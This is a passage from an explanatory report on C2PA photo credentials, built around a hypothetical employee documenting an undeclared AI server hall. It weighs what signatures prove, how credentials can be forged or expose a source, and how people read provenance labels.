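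A stored copy of the manifest could also help if the company tried to discredit the photograph with a near-copy. Young and colleagues describe a version of this trick in which an AI tool makes a trivial change to the real photograph, then signs the result and accurately records that it used AI. If the employee's manifest were in a repository, the official could find it and see that a camera had signed the picture earlier. Young and colleagues think a shared system of repositories might one day make this routine.

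If a photograph goes straight to one official, the original file provides all of this without a server. Recovery is more useful when a photograph has spread publicly and nobody knows where it came from.

### Should a source remove the metadata?

People who advise anonymous sources often tell them to remove metadata before sharing a file, because it can help identify the person who made the recording. Some submission systems encourage or automate the removal. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from WITNESS in which a documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously. The filmmaker's production software supports C2PA and asked for a name, an email address and a country during installation.

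A tool that removes all metadata also removes the manifest. If the employee follows the usual advice to remove metadata, the official gets a photograph with no cryptographic evidence that a camera took it. Nobody can recreate the camera's signature from that copy, and a timestamp added later cannot prove that the photograph existed any earlier.

The employee could partly avoid the conflict by sending the original to one trusted recipient, who uses the manifest to check the photograph and then removes the metadata before publication. The public does not need the manifest to view the photograph.

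| What the employee does | Who can check the signature | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the metadata and sends the cleaned copy | Nobody | The company can call the picture a fake, and the signature cannot refute this |
| Sends the original to a trusted recipient, who publishes a finding and a cleaned copy | The recipient, and any expert the recipient chooses | The public has to trust the recipient, who now holds data that may identify the employee |
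| Publishes the original | Everyone, including the company | Everything in the manifest becomes public |

For an employee who wants both anonymity and credibility, the second option is usually the best, but the company can dispute a check it cannot repeat. The recipient could answer this by having a second, independent organisation examine the original and publish its own finding. Both should use a validator on their own computers where they can, because uploading the photograph to a public checking page gives it to whoever runs the page.

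The recipient could also publish a hash of the original. If the file later becomes public in a court case, anyone could confirm that the recipient had this exact file when the hash was published. But a plain hash could expose the employee, because a company that searched the employee's phone could hash every photograph on it and look for a match. To prevent this, the recipient can add a long random number to the file before hashing and keep the number secret until the court case.

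A newspaper that publishes the cleaned copy can sign it with its own certificate. C2PA generally advises against replacing one manifest with another, but it gives a possible exception for a publisher that wants to remove the capture and editing details and leave only its own information. Readers could then confirm that the newspaper published the picture, but they would have to trust the newspaper's claim that a camera took it.

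The first option is hard to justify if the recipient is competent and the employee trusts them. An employee who doesn't trust the recipient can send a cleaned copy first and keep the original somewhere safe to send later, though the company might find it.

### Laws on marking AI content and keeping credentials

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks on their output, and those who make deepfakes with AI to disclose this. AI systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Companies that don't comply can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their global revenue, whichever is higher.

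These duties concern AI-made content and do not require cameras to sign photographs. A platform that strips a camera's credential does not appear to breach them. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, obliges the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists labelling deepfakes as one way to do so. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that such labels stay attached when users reshare content. As Rijsbosch and colleagues describe them, neither measure includes a similar safeguard for real photographs.

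California's AI Transparency Act goes further. Young and colleagues described its requirements as they stood in January 2026, when the process of amending the law was still under way:

| From | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | Providers of generative AI | Put hidden disclosures in AI-made content, offer visible ones, and provide a free public tool for detecting the content |
| January 2027 | Large online platforms | Detect provenance data that follows an established standard, keep it where technically feasible, and let users inspect it |
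| January 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Offer users the option of adding provenance data |

The platform duty matters most for the employee's photograph because it covers data from capture devices as well as AI tools. The platform must also show users when such data reliably indicates that a device captured the content. All the upload tests predate the start of this duty.

If a platform compresses a picture but keeps the camera's manifest, the manifest will not match the new file, and an ordinary user may find that more suspicious than a missing credential. The platform could avoid this by recording the compression in a second manifest, as an editing program does with a crop. Young and colleagues recommend that platforms explore adding manifests when they transform media, and that they let users download the complete record. Even then, the official would need the original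 file to check the camera's hash.

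## What does a valid signature prove?

Suppose the official has the employee's original file, and the validator grades it as Trusted. The official still has to decide whether the photograph is genuine, which involves several separate claims. A signature supports some of them strongly and others hardly at all.

### Eight claims about one photograph

| Claim | What a valid credential contributes | What else the official needs |
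|---|---|---|
| The bytes are unchanged since signing | Almost complete proof, except for exclusion ranges | The validator's codes, to see what the hash leaves out |
| A certain key signed them | Almost complete proof | Evidence that nobody had stolen the key |
| The key belongs to a certain kind of device | A certificate from an accepted authority | Up-to-date revocation information |
| The pixels came from the device's sensor | Strong evidence if the sensor signs, weaker evidence if software does | Known flaws in that model on that date, and ideally the device itself |
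| The capture fell within certain times | A latest time from a trusted timestamp, and an earliest time only if the signed data includes a fresh token | Details in the scene that the official can date |
| It happened at a certain place | At most, the location that the device reported | Features that match a known building, or a visit |
| Nobody arranged the scene | Nothing direct | Other witnesses, and records such as deliveries and electricity use |
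| The scene means what the employee says | Nothing | The developer's declarations, ownership records and somebody who understands the equipment |

Most of these claims can be true even if the next one is false. For example, a key can sign a file without belonging to a camera, and a camera can sign pixels that its sensor never measured, as the Nikon and Pixel forgeries showed.

The official can also establish the later claims without the earlier ones. For example, if an inspector visits the hall and finds the racks, it matters little whether anyone signed the photograph.

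None of the eight claims is about who took the picture. Since version 2.0, the specification has tied trust to the product that signs and no longer counts people or organisations as "actors". A manifest can include a statement of identity, but the statement's reliability depends on the separate identity scheme the signer used. C2PA also warns that an attacker might insert a name into a camera's signing process, hoping viewers will assume the manufacturer checked it.

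Better signing technology strengthens the claims about the file and the device, but these may already be the strongest part of the employee's case. To illustrate, suppose the official is 99% sure of each of the first five claims, and 70% sure of each of the last three, assuming in each case that the claims before it are true. The chance that all eight are true is then

0.99⁵ × 0.7³ ≈ 0.33,

or 33%. A perfect signature that made the first five certain would raise this only to 34%. Outside evidence that raised each of the last three to 90% would bring it to 69%.

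Publicity for signing devices sometimes obscures the limits of what a signature proves. Apple said in its press release for the iPhone 18 Pro, quoted by Gizmodo, that users could "prove the authenticity of a photo" because the sensor signs every pixel. The signature is good evidence of where the pixels came from, but it doesn't show where the photo was taken, whether the scene was staged or what the photo means. Golaszewski and colleagues complain that promotional material for C2PA has also overstated what the standard delivers, and that policymakers may trust it too much as a result.

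### A real hall, really photographed

Suppose the employee's camera worked perfectly and nobody tampered with the file. The company could still have a good answer to the photograph.

The hall may belong to another company, since many operators buy similar racks and cooling equipment and their server halls look much alike. A signed location would help, but it records only what the phone's receiver reported. Reception is often poor inside large buildings, and somebody with a transmitter can feed a receiver false signals. If the location is in an exclusion range, anyone could have changed it after signing. The official would do better to look for door numbers, column spacing or serial numbers that a supplier can trace to a buyer. A series of overlapping signed photographs that starts at a recognisable entrance would be stronger still, because it connects the hall to a building the official can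 identify.

The company may have already declared the hall without the employee knowing, since few employees see what their employer tells a regulator. The official can check the declaration, but should also compare its details with the photograph. If the company declared a hall with 40 racks and the photograph shows 80, the employee was wrong to call the hall undeclared but may still have found something the company concealed.

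Someone may also have staged the scene. An employee with a grudge could put a false label on a rack, or a rival could fill a rented room with empty cabinets and blinking lights. In C2PA's threat model, such cases count as attacks on human assumptions. The camera correctly records and signs what comes through the lens, but the viewer draws a false conclusion about the event. The same passage mentions optical illusions designed for cameras.

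No improvement in signing can detect a staged scene, so the official has to ask how hard the scene would have been to stage. A close-up of one rack with a project name on it is very easy to fake. A wide view of a working hall needs a large room, hundreds of pieces of equipment and people to move them, all of which leave traces. Electricity bills and delivery records can show whether the equipment was running or idle, and other employees may also remember the room.

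The company can use the same method in its defence. If it moves the racks out for a day and photographs the empty room with a signing camera, the credential will be valid and the photograph will be real. The same is true if it photographs a different empty room with the right number on the door. An official has to apply the same doubts to the company's signed photographs as to the employee's.

A photographer can often mislead people without staging anything, by leaving something out of the frame or adding a false caption.

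### How far should a valid credential move the odds?

The official can treat the credential as one piece of evidence among several and estimate how much more often it would accompany a genuine photograph than a fabricated one. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the official then multiplies the odds that the photograph is genuine by this ratio.

The figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Suppose that 5% of genuine insiders' files arrive with a valid credential. The figure is low because most insiders have no signing device and many credentials get lost on the way. Suppose also that capable services (intelligence services and others with similar means) make 1% of all fabrications and attach a valid credential to 50% of them, while hoaxers do so for 0.1% of theirs.

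For 100,000 genuine files and 100,000 fabrications, the numbers come out like this:

| Who made the file | Files | Share with a valid credential | Files with a valid credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine insiders | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 |
| Hoaxers | 99,000 | 0.1% | 99 |
| Capable services | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |

A valid credential therefore accompanies 5,000 genuine files and 599 fabrications, and the ratio is

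5,000 ÷ 599 ≈ 8.3.

Suppose the official first gave the photograph a 20% chance of being genuine, or odds of 1 to 4. The credential multiplies those odds by 8.3, which raises them to about 2 to 1, or a 68% chance.

Now suppose that capable services make 10% of fabrications and nothing else changes. The 90,000 files from hoaxers include 90 with a valid credential, and the 10,000 from services include 5,000. The ratio becomes

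5,000 ÷ 5,090 ≈ 0.98,

so the official should stay at about 20%. If services made an even larger share, a valid credential would count slightly against the photograph. This is less strange than it sounds. A well-equipped forger takes care to attach a credential, whereas most honest insiders in this example have no way to provide one.

The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the first version of the example. The last column gives the effect when the credential is missing.

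| Input | A valid credential multiplies the odds by | A missing credential multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 8.3 | 0.96 |
| Capable services make no fabrications | 50 | 0.95 |
| Capable services make 10% of fabrications | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Capable services succeed 5% of the time instead of 50% | 34 | 0.95 |
| Hoaxers never succeed | 10 | 0.95 |
| Hoaxers succeed 1% of the time | 3.4 | 0.96 |
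| Genuine files carry a credential 50% of the time | 83 | 0.50 |

The multiplier depends most on how many fabrications come from capable services, how often those services succeed, and how often genuine insiders sign. Stopping hoaxers completely would raise it only from 8.3 to 10, because most credentialed fakes come from the services.

The official should therefore ask who would gain from a fake. A capable service is very unlikely to be involved when the recording is a photograph of a dented car in an insurance claim, but the share could be well above 1% for evidence that could restrict a leading AI developer or embarrass its government. The device also matters, because services may succeed much less often if it signs in the sensor, while a public exploit for a particular phone makes success more likely for hoaxers as well.

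The calculation compares genuine photographs only with fabricated ones. The employee might instead have photographed a declared hall and misdescribed it. Such an employee would use the same kinds of devices as an honest one, so their files would also carry a credential 5% of the time. The ratio is then 5 ÷ 5, or 1, so the official can't use the credential to tell the two apart and needs the declaration instead.

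The official also cannot multiply the odds by 8.3 again for every further photograph from the same phone, because if somebody took over the phone, all of its photographs are suspect. Evidence from a second employee with a different device adds much more than another photograph from the first phone.

### What a missing credential means

In the starting example, 95,000 of the genuine files and 99,401 of the fabrications have no valid credential. The ratio is

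95,000 ÷ 99,401 ≈ 0.96,

which would lower the official's 20% to about 19%. The official should hardly react to a missing credential, because almost every file lacks one, whether it is genuine or fake.

A missing credential matters more if the official has a specific reason to expect one. Suppose the employee claims to have taken the photograph with a Pixel 10's ordinary camera app and to have sent the untouched file. If 95% of genuine files with that history carry a credential, 5% lack one, while nearly all files from hoaxers who tell the same story lack one. A missing credential would then divide the odds that the photograph is genuine by about 20, lowering the official's estimate from 20% to roughly 1%. Before drawing that conclusion, the official should ask the employee to send the file again by another route, since a messaging app may have stripped the manifest without the employee noticing.

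A missing credential will also mean more if signing becomes common. If half of genuine insiders' files carried a credential, a missing one would halve the odds that a recording is genuine, which is unfair to an honest employee with an old phone. Young and colleagues expect that people may grow more sceptical of media without credentials as they see more media with them. They suggest that checking tools may then need to show explicitly that they cannot establish a file's provenance, so that people look for other evidence. One of their examples is a citizen who records human rights abuses and may have no signing tool.

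### When two signals contradict each other

A file can carry several marks of its origin, and they can disagree. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) made 500 pictures with an image generator and put an invisible watermark in each to mark it as AI-made. They then signed each picture with a manifest that recorded only that a program called PhotoEditor had edited it, and left out the code that would have disclosed the use of AI.

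All 500 pictures ended up with a cryptographically valid manifest that contradicted their readable watermark. Nemecek and colleagues submitted one picture to the Content Authenticity Initiative's public checking page, which displayed it as human-edited and did not mention AI. When they attached an honest manifest to the same picture, the page identified it as AI-generated. The page checked only the manifest, not the watermark.

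The demonstration has limits. Nemecek and colleagues signed with a home-made certificate, so the page showed a warning that the issuer was not recognised, and an official who insisted on the Trusted grade would have rejected the file. They argue that a certificate from an accepted authority would remove this warning, but they did not test one. They also describe the manifests as asserting human authorship, which is generous, since the manifests record only that somebody edited a picture. None of the manifests contained the claim that a camera had taken the picture, which would be a more dangerous falsehood in the employee's case.

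They propose checking both signals and comparing them. This method correctly classified all 3,500 of their test images, including 1,500 that they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The perfect score is partly due to a robust watermark they had added themselves. A forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark, or try to remove the watermark. If no watermark can be detected, the comparison won't reveal the forgery.

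The official should still run such a check on the employee's photograph. If the camera's signature is valid and the file matches its hash, but a detector finds an AI watermark, then either the detector is wrong or the watermark was already there when the device signed. The employee might have photographed an AI-made picture on a screen or fed one into a compromised phone. Nemecek and colleagues did not test whether their watermark survives being photographed off a screen, so finding no watermark would not rule out a photographed screen.

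### Turning the signals around

The company could also create contradictions on purpose. Young and colleagues define a *reversal attack* as a trick that makes real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. They illustrate it with three scenarios but do not measure how often such attacks succeed.

The first is the trick mentioned earlier, a trivial AI edit to a real photograph. If the company erased one cable from the employee's photograph and published the result, people's conclusions would depend on what the checking tool displayed. A tool that reads only the watermark may report just that the picture is AI-generated or modified. If the tool shows the original as a thumbnail and marks the edited region, viewers can see that the edit removed a cable and did not change the racks.

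In the second scenario, the attacker starts with an AI-made picture and removes its manifest and watermark. They take a screen capture, sign it with a certificate stolen from someone else's device, and add a statement that a camera captured it. A validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the validator's information is up to date.

In the third scenario, an attacker changes the date in a photograph's ordinary, unsigned metadata so that a current event looks like an old one. The attacker doesn't need to forge a signature. A tool that displays unsigned metadata next to signed information gives the false date undeserved credibility. Young and colleagues propose that validators leave out unsigned metadata.

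They also describe a paradox with AI detectors: the better a detector works, the more people trust it, and the more harm its remaining mistakes can do. The same probably applies to signatures. A forger gains little while few people pay attention to credentials, but a working exploit becomes much more valuable once regulators and courts rely on them. C2PA's threat model includes the opposite danger, in which frequent forgeries frustrate people so much that they stop using credentials.

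### How people read the labels

The official can study a validator's codes, but most people who see the published photograph will see a short label at most. Experiments suggest that people often take a label about a file's origin as a judgment about whether its content is true.

The largest experiment tested C2PA-style labels on news pictures. In *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*, Trattner, Forstner and colleagues (2026) showed article previews to 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Some previews had no label, some had only a logo, and others had labels with more detail. On seven-point scales, the most detailed label raised the images' credibility by 0.77 points and trust in the news source by 0.50. The logo alone raised them by only 0.09 and 0.13.

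This is encouraging for newspapers, and the gain in trust was slightly larger for outlets that people trusted less. But the researchers supplied some of the details where the real ones were not public, and used the same placeholder text for edits throughout. Participants trusted pictures with longer labels more, even though part of the text was filler. A forger who obtained a valid credential would presumably gain trust in the same way.

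Warnings can reduce trust in honest pictures. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the US and UK rated posts in an imitation social media feed, first without provenance information and then with it. An "invalid" credential on honest media lowered trust by 1.14 points on the rating scale, and an "incomplete" one lowered it by 0.53. Trust in deceptive composites fell by only 0.65 to 0.75 points when the provenance information showed that they combined several pictures.

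Only two posts in the experiment had the "invalid" mark, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other pictures. The drop is still worrying for the employee, because a platform that compresses a photograph but keeps its manifest can produce such a mismatch. Feng and colleagues concluded that people confuse the credibility of the provenance record with that of the picture. One participant wanted to replace "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". Another thought the name Adobe in the record meant that somebody had manipulated the image.

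Two other experiments tested labels on AI-made images rather than camera credentials, but found a similar habit. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge the claims in 24 social media posts. Half the posts had AI-made images and half had human-made ones, with equal numbers of true and false claims in each half.

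For false claims with AI-made images, people answered correctly 84.9% of the time if the image had a label and 82.1% if it did not. But people in the groups that saw labels were also more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs, and less likely to believe true claims that came with labelled AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. If the employee's hall turns out to belong to somebody else, the official is looking at a real photograph with a false caption.

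*Implied Authenticity Effect?* (Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, 2026) found a related side effect among 877 Instagram users in Germany. Each person in the label groups saw six AI-made images, only three of which were labelled. The labels made people doubt the labelled images by about 0.27 standard deviations, as intended. They also made people slightly more willing to believe that the events in unlabelled images had happened, an effect about a fifth as large.

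None of these experiments measured how a missing camera credential affects belief in an ordinary photograph. If people read a missing credential as information about the picture, as they do with a missing AI label, they will tend to distrust genuine recordings from people who had no signing device.

An official or newspaper that publishes a finding should therefore write out what the check established, such as "A Sony camera signed this file, and we have matched the room to the company's building." Readers learn much more from this than from a badge, and they can see which parts of the conclusion rest on the signature and which on the investigation.

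### Why a signature is still worth having

Signing can be useful without proving everything. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA for high-stakes uses at present, but still call provenance signals an achievable and useful partial step towards judging whether a picture is real.

A signature makes forgery harder. Anyone with an image generator can produce an unsigned picture of a server hall in seconds, but signing it convincingly requires at least a suitable device and a way to fool it. In the illustrative example, if the only possible forgers are hoaxers, a valid credential multiplies the odds that the recording is genuine by 50. That is strong evidence in the many disputes that don't interest any intelligence service.

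A signature also shows whether the file has changed since the camera signed it. If the company later circulates a version without the racks, the official can show which version the camera signed. The employee also cannot add racks after the first story fails to convince without invalidating the signature. Detectors cannot provide this because they only estimate whether a picture looks synthetic. Young and colleagues even call a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake.

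Finally, a signature gives investigators something to check, because the credential may name the camera model, a time and a place. The official can ask to examine the camera, have the employee take a test picture with it, and compare the two files. The official can also request electricity records for that hour. A forger has to keep all of these consistent, which is harder than reporting what happened.

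A lead can be less certain than proof. In the first version of the example, the credential raised the chance that the photograph was genuine from 20% to 68%. That would be a poor basis for fining the company, but it could well justify sending an inspector to the hall.

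## Does signing a recording expose the person who made it?

The details that help an official check the photograph can also help the company work out who took it. A time or a place rules out many employees, and a serial number may lead to just one.

### What a credential can reveal

| Detail in the file | How it could lead to the employee |
|---|---|
| Device serial number | The manufacturer or shop may know who bought the device |
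| Certificate in a person's name | Anyone who opens the manifest can read the name |
| Account details | Editing software may add the name of whoever is logged in |
| Location | It shows which site to investigate |
| Time | The company can look up who was in the building |
| A key that signed several pictures | Somebody can match the photograph to one that the employee posted openly |

A signature can expose someone whose name appears nowhere in the file if their camera signs everything with the same key. Suppose an employee anonymously releases a signed recording, but last year posted a signed holiday photo under their own name. Anyone who finds the same public key in both files can conclude that one camera made both.

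The C2PA standard does not require personal details. A separate specification now covers identity and lets people attach verified names to their files, according to *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, Kaye and Dixon's (2025) review of the standard for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Under C2PA's guidance, products should get the creator's consent before collecting provenance data, but C2PA cannot force companies to follow it. The review also quotes an election specialist who tested the standard and warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata".

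A fictional scenario from WITNESS shows how signing could accidentally expose a documentary filmmaker. Her editing software adds her account details to every file she exports, and the option to turn this off is in an advanced settings panel that she has never opened, so when she sends a clip anonymously, it still contains her name. The scenario is one of seven in a report that WITNESS announced in *Trustworthy by Design* in July 2026. In the same report, as quoted by Masnick, WITNESS warns that signing can also leave traces outside the file. When a device requests a timestamp or sends a manifest to a repository, the server may record which device contacted it, when and from where.

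In its harms assessment, C2PA (2024) rates loss of anonymity as high in both severity and likelihood. It rates the tracking of dissidents through manifest repositories, and demands for sensitive information from them, as equally severe but less likely. An internal task force judged these ratings, drawing on WITNESS's consultations, so they do not measure how often the harms occur.

### Who can connect a photograph to its photographer

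Sony and Nikon have required photographers to register before their cameras can sign. A manufacturer that records which customer received which certificate can identify the employee who made the recording, and a court can order it to do so. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that the authority that issued a certificate can always recognise it, because C2PA supports signing only with traditional certificates. If a journalist lends the employee a camera, the certificate may identify the journalist or their newspaper, and the company can then ask whom the journalist met.

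Each of the Pixel 10's one-use certificates has its own key, so nobody can match two pictures by their keys. Lynch and Hanna add that Google's certificate authorities do not log information, such as internet addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user. They conclude that not even Google could use the certificates to link a user's pictures.

Paquin is more cautious, because one-use certificates stop viewers from linking pictures but do not stop the issuer from recognising and tracing each certificate. The employee's protection against Google therefore depends on Google's no-logging policy, which outsiders cannot easily check. A court asking about an old photograph might get very little, but a government could try to force Google to start keeping records, and users might never find out.

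On the iPhone 18 Pro, every finished reference image has the same Apple signature. Apple says an outside observer cannot tell whether any two of them came from the same device. Schneier (2026), in *Apple's Verified Photography System*, wrote that the system could verify that several images came from one iPhone, but a commenter pointed out that this contradicts Apple's description.

Apple keeps a private record of which sensor took which photograph, so that it can revoke pictures. It promises that it can revoke a fraudulent image without exposing the photographer, but this protects the photographer only from the public. A court could order Apple to name the sensor, then use factory and sales records to find the phone and its buyer. If Apple revoked all of one sensor's pictures on the same day, people might also guess that they came from the same sensor.

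An undeveloped digital negative reveals more. Another commenter on Schneier's post quotes Apple's support page, which warns that such a file may include the device's serial number and the full frame, even if the photographer zoomed in. 9to5Mac's *Apple is working on a way to authenticate...* described a similar warning in a test version of the software. The employee should develop the photograph before sharing it, unless they trust the recipient with the serial number.

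Gregory, who comes from human rights work and helped with C2PA's harms modelling, praises Apple for not tying trust in an image to the photographer's identity, and approves of leaving out location, which can be inaccurate as well as compromising. Developers quoted by InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) objected that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Outsiders can only partly check that cloud. *Unlocking Apple’s Private Cloud Compute* (2026) notes that it lacks reproducible builds, which would let experts compile the published code themselves and confirm that Apple runs the same program.

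| Design | Who has to keep what secret | What a court or a hostile state might obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Camera with a registered customer | The manufacturer: who received which certificate | The customer's name, and other pictures signed with the same key |
| Pixel 10 | Google: anything that connects a certificate to a phone | Little, if Google follows its policy; more if a government forces a change |
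| iPhone 18 Pro, developed image | Apple: which sensor took which photograph | The sensor, and probably the phone and its buyer |
| iPhone 18 Pro, undeveloped negative | Everyone who has the file: the serial number | The serial number, from any recipient |

None of these designs helps if the police or the company search the employee's phone and find the photograph. Analysts can also sometimes match pictures to a camera by the faint noise pattern of its sensor, which a signature does not hide.

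### What it costs to remove details

The employee can use an editing program to remove some of the revealing assertions, which C2PA calls *redaction*. The camera's claim still contains the hash of each removed assertion, so the claim's signature still verifies. The recipient can see that something is missing, usually what kind of information it was, and sometimes why it was removed. For example, sample code in *c2pa 0.83.0*, the docs.rs documentation for a C2PA software library, gives personal information as the reason.

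The official loses whatever evidence the assertion provided. Without the location, the official has to identify the building from the picture alone. Redaction can also remove more than the employee intended, because one assertion may contain both the location and the camera model. The program can write a new assertion with only the camera model, but that assertion carries the program's signature instead of the camera's.

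Redaction removes only assertions, so the camera's certificate and public key stay in the file. The leftover hash of a removed assertion can also be a risk. If the assertion contained only a serial number, somebody could hash every plausible serial number and look for a match, unless the camera had mixed a random number into the assertion before hashing it.

An older version of C2PA's implementation guidance describes another option, encrypting the information about the capture device. A recipient with the decryption key could read the details and confirm that the camera signed them, while everyone else would see only scrambled data. But the camera has to encrypt the details before it signs, so the employee cannot add this protection later.

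### How the company could find the employee anyway

Unlinkable keys can protect someone who photographs a protest from within a crowd of ten thousand. They offer less protection to an insider who photographs a particular aisle in a secured server hall, because very few people could have taken that picture.

Suppose the company has 2,000 badge-holders. The photograph becomes public with its credential, which proves that the employee took it within a certain ten minutes. The company can now narrow down the suspects:

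1. Its badge records show that 120 people were in the building during those ten minutes.
2. Of these, 6 had access to the aisle in the photograph.
3. The angle of the picture suggests how high the phone was and where the photographer stood. Only 1 of the 6 has a suitable height and walked past that spot, according to the security cameras.

The company has narrowed the group of people who could have made the recording by a factor of about 2,000 without using the camera's key. The time reduced the group by a factor of about 17, the aisle by 20 and the viewpoint by 6.

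The next table shows how the group grows as the time window lengthens, if 5% of the people in the building have access to the aisle and one in six of those fits the viewpoint. All the figures are illustrative.

| Time window that the credential proves | People in the building | With access to the aisle | Who also fit the viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes | 120 | 6 | 1 |
| One working day | 900 | 45 | 7 or 8 |
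| One month | 1,800 | 90 | 15 |
| No proven time | 2,000 | 100 | 16 or 17 |

The larger groups are probably underestimates, because the company can't easily check who walked past a spot if it doesn't know when to look. But the picture itself may narrow down the time, for instance if it shows a rack that technicians replaced the next day.

The type of device narrows the group further. A Pixel's one-time key hides which Pixel took the photograph, but the credential still shows that a Pixel did. If one in ten employees owns that model, the group of 45 in the one-day row shrinks to 4 or 5 before anyone considers the viewpoint. WITNESS describes a similar danger for a human rights group that signs its footage anonymously. The signature shows which tool the group used, and so few people in the region use that tool that the group can be identified.

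The company may also accuse the wrong person. If each of the three steps has a 90% chance of keeping the real photographer on the list, the chance that all three do is

0.9³ ≈ 0.73,

or 73%. In the other 27% of cases, the company ends up with nobody or with an innocent colleague.

### Keeping the group of suspects large

The simplest protection is again to send the original only to a trusted recipient. An official who is legally bound to keep it confidential can use the exact time and publish only that a phone signed the photograph in July. The official could also use the photograph only as a reason to inspect the site, then rely on what the inspectors find. If the photograph itself becomes evidence in a case against the company, the company will probably demand the original, and a court may agree.

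Keeping the photograph secret for a while can help protect the person who took it if the company deletes its records. Suppose the company keeps security footage for 30 days and badge records for a year. After two months, it can still identify the 6 people with access to the aisle, but it no longer has the footage to check who walked past the spot. But the hall keeps operating in the meantime, and the company has more time to empty it.

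The employee can also make the proven time less precise. If an iPhone is offline from the evening before the photograph is taken until the evening after, the time can be narrowed only to a window of about a day. In the example, that leaves 7 or 8 suspects instead of 1, and the photograph still disproves a claim that the company emptied the hall in March. On a C2PA photograph, the employee could replace the trusted timestamp with a later one, as the company might do to discredit the photograph, but would also have to redact the capture time from the metadata. The official may need the exact time, for example to compare it with electricity records, so the employee should keep an untouched copy if that is safe.

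### Proving that a signature exists without showing it

A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The employee could use one to prove, without showing the signature or the certificate, that a trusted device signed the photograph.

The toy signature from earlier can illustrate this. The picture's hash was 685, and the signature 50 was valid because 50 to the power of 3, divided by 1081, leaves a remainder of 685. The employee can prove that they know such a number without revealing it:

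1. The employee picks a secret random number, say 7. They raise it to the power of 3, divide by 1081 and send the remainder, 343, to the official.
2. The official tosses a coin.
3. If it lands on heads, the employee reveals the 7, and the official checks that it gives 343.
4. If it lands on tails, the employee multiplies 7 by the signature and sends 350. The official raises 350 to the power of 3 and divides by 1081, which leaves 378. Multiplying 343 by 685 and dividing by 1081 also leaves 378, so the answer is correct.

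The official cannot work out the signature from 350 without knowing the random number. A forger who has no signature can prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not for both, because anyone who knew both answers could divide 350 by 7 and get the signature. So the forger has a 50% chance of passing one round, and about a one in a million chance of passing 20 rounds, each with a new random number.

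This toy proof still reveals the public key, which could identify the camera. Paquin has built a prototype that also hides the public key and the certificate's serial number and dates. It produces an anonymous version of a signed file, with the proof included, so the employee and the official do not have to exchange messages. The proof shows that nobody has changed the file, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the certificate was valid when the employee made the anonymous version. The employee can take the photograph with an ordinary C2PA camera and make the proof afterwards. Even the authority that issued the certificate cannot trace the anonymous version.

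Current validators would have to be modified to read these files. Paquin does not report how long a proof takes to compute, but speed matters less here than inside a camera, because the employee needs only one proof and can compute it at home. In an earlier draft, Paquin described the approach as practical but in need of more experiments.

Hiding the certificate also makes it harder to detect fakes. The official cannot check whether the authority has revoked a certificate whose serial number is hidden, so the proof would also have to show that the certificate has not been revoked. The official also could not tell whether ten anonymous photographs came from ten phones or from one that somebody had taken over.

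Paquin's second prototype uses BBS signatures, which let a person reveal selected facts from a credential without making the credential traceable. In one of Paquin's scenarios, a whistleblower signs recordings with an identity issued by their employer, but even the employer cannot tell who signed. The official would learn only that the source is one of the company's 2,000 badge-holders. C2PA would have to change its specification to support this, and the employer would have to issue suitable credentials.

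These proofs hide the signer but not the picture, so the company can still study the aisle and the viewpoint. The employee could crop the photograph to make the viewpoint harder to work out, but an ordinary crop breaks the camera's signature. Paquin points to VerITAS, a prototype by the Stanford researchers Trisha Datta, Binyi Chen and Dan Boneh, as one way to keep the evidence after somebody edits a signed picture. Even with such a system, a crop that hides where the photographer stood may also remove the door numbers and columns that the official needs to identify the building.

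## Could an employee use a signing device inside a secured AI facility?

An employee who has a phone that signs its photographs, and who accepts the risk of being identified, still has to get the phone into the room with the evidence. Whether that is possible depends on the site. In an ordinary office, the employee probably carries a phone all day. Many commercial data centres restrict photography, and some ban recording equipment altogether. A site that follows the rules for classified work would not let the phone in.

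### The developer's office

AI developers publish little about where their staff may carry phones. The best public guide to what a developer might require is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, a US research institute. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The report describes five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should withstand the most capable states.

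At SL1, the company relies on employees to keep sensitive data on company devices and networks. SL2 requires the company to keep weights only on servers, admit only authorised people to the data centre, and restrict and log visitors. The physical measures for these two levels do not mention phones or cameras. An employee at such a company could photograph a whiteboard or monitor without passing any check, although company policy might still forbid it.

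It is hard to know which developers have gone further, because this information is not public, according to the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights. The speaker said that some researchers still had weights on their laptops, but expected developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres.

Even if the weights were confined, some of the evidence would still be in the office. The server hall may be hundreds of kilometres away, but the plans, budgets and emails about it are probably there. According to a later RAND report, the techniques behind AI progress are much harder to contain than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A developer that wanted to protect these techniques too would have a reason to extend strict rules to its offices.

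### Commercial data centres

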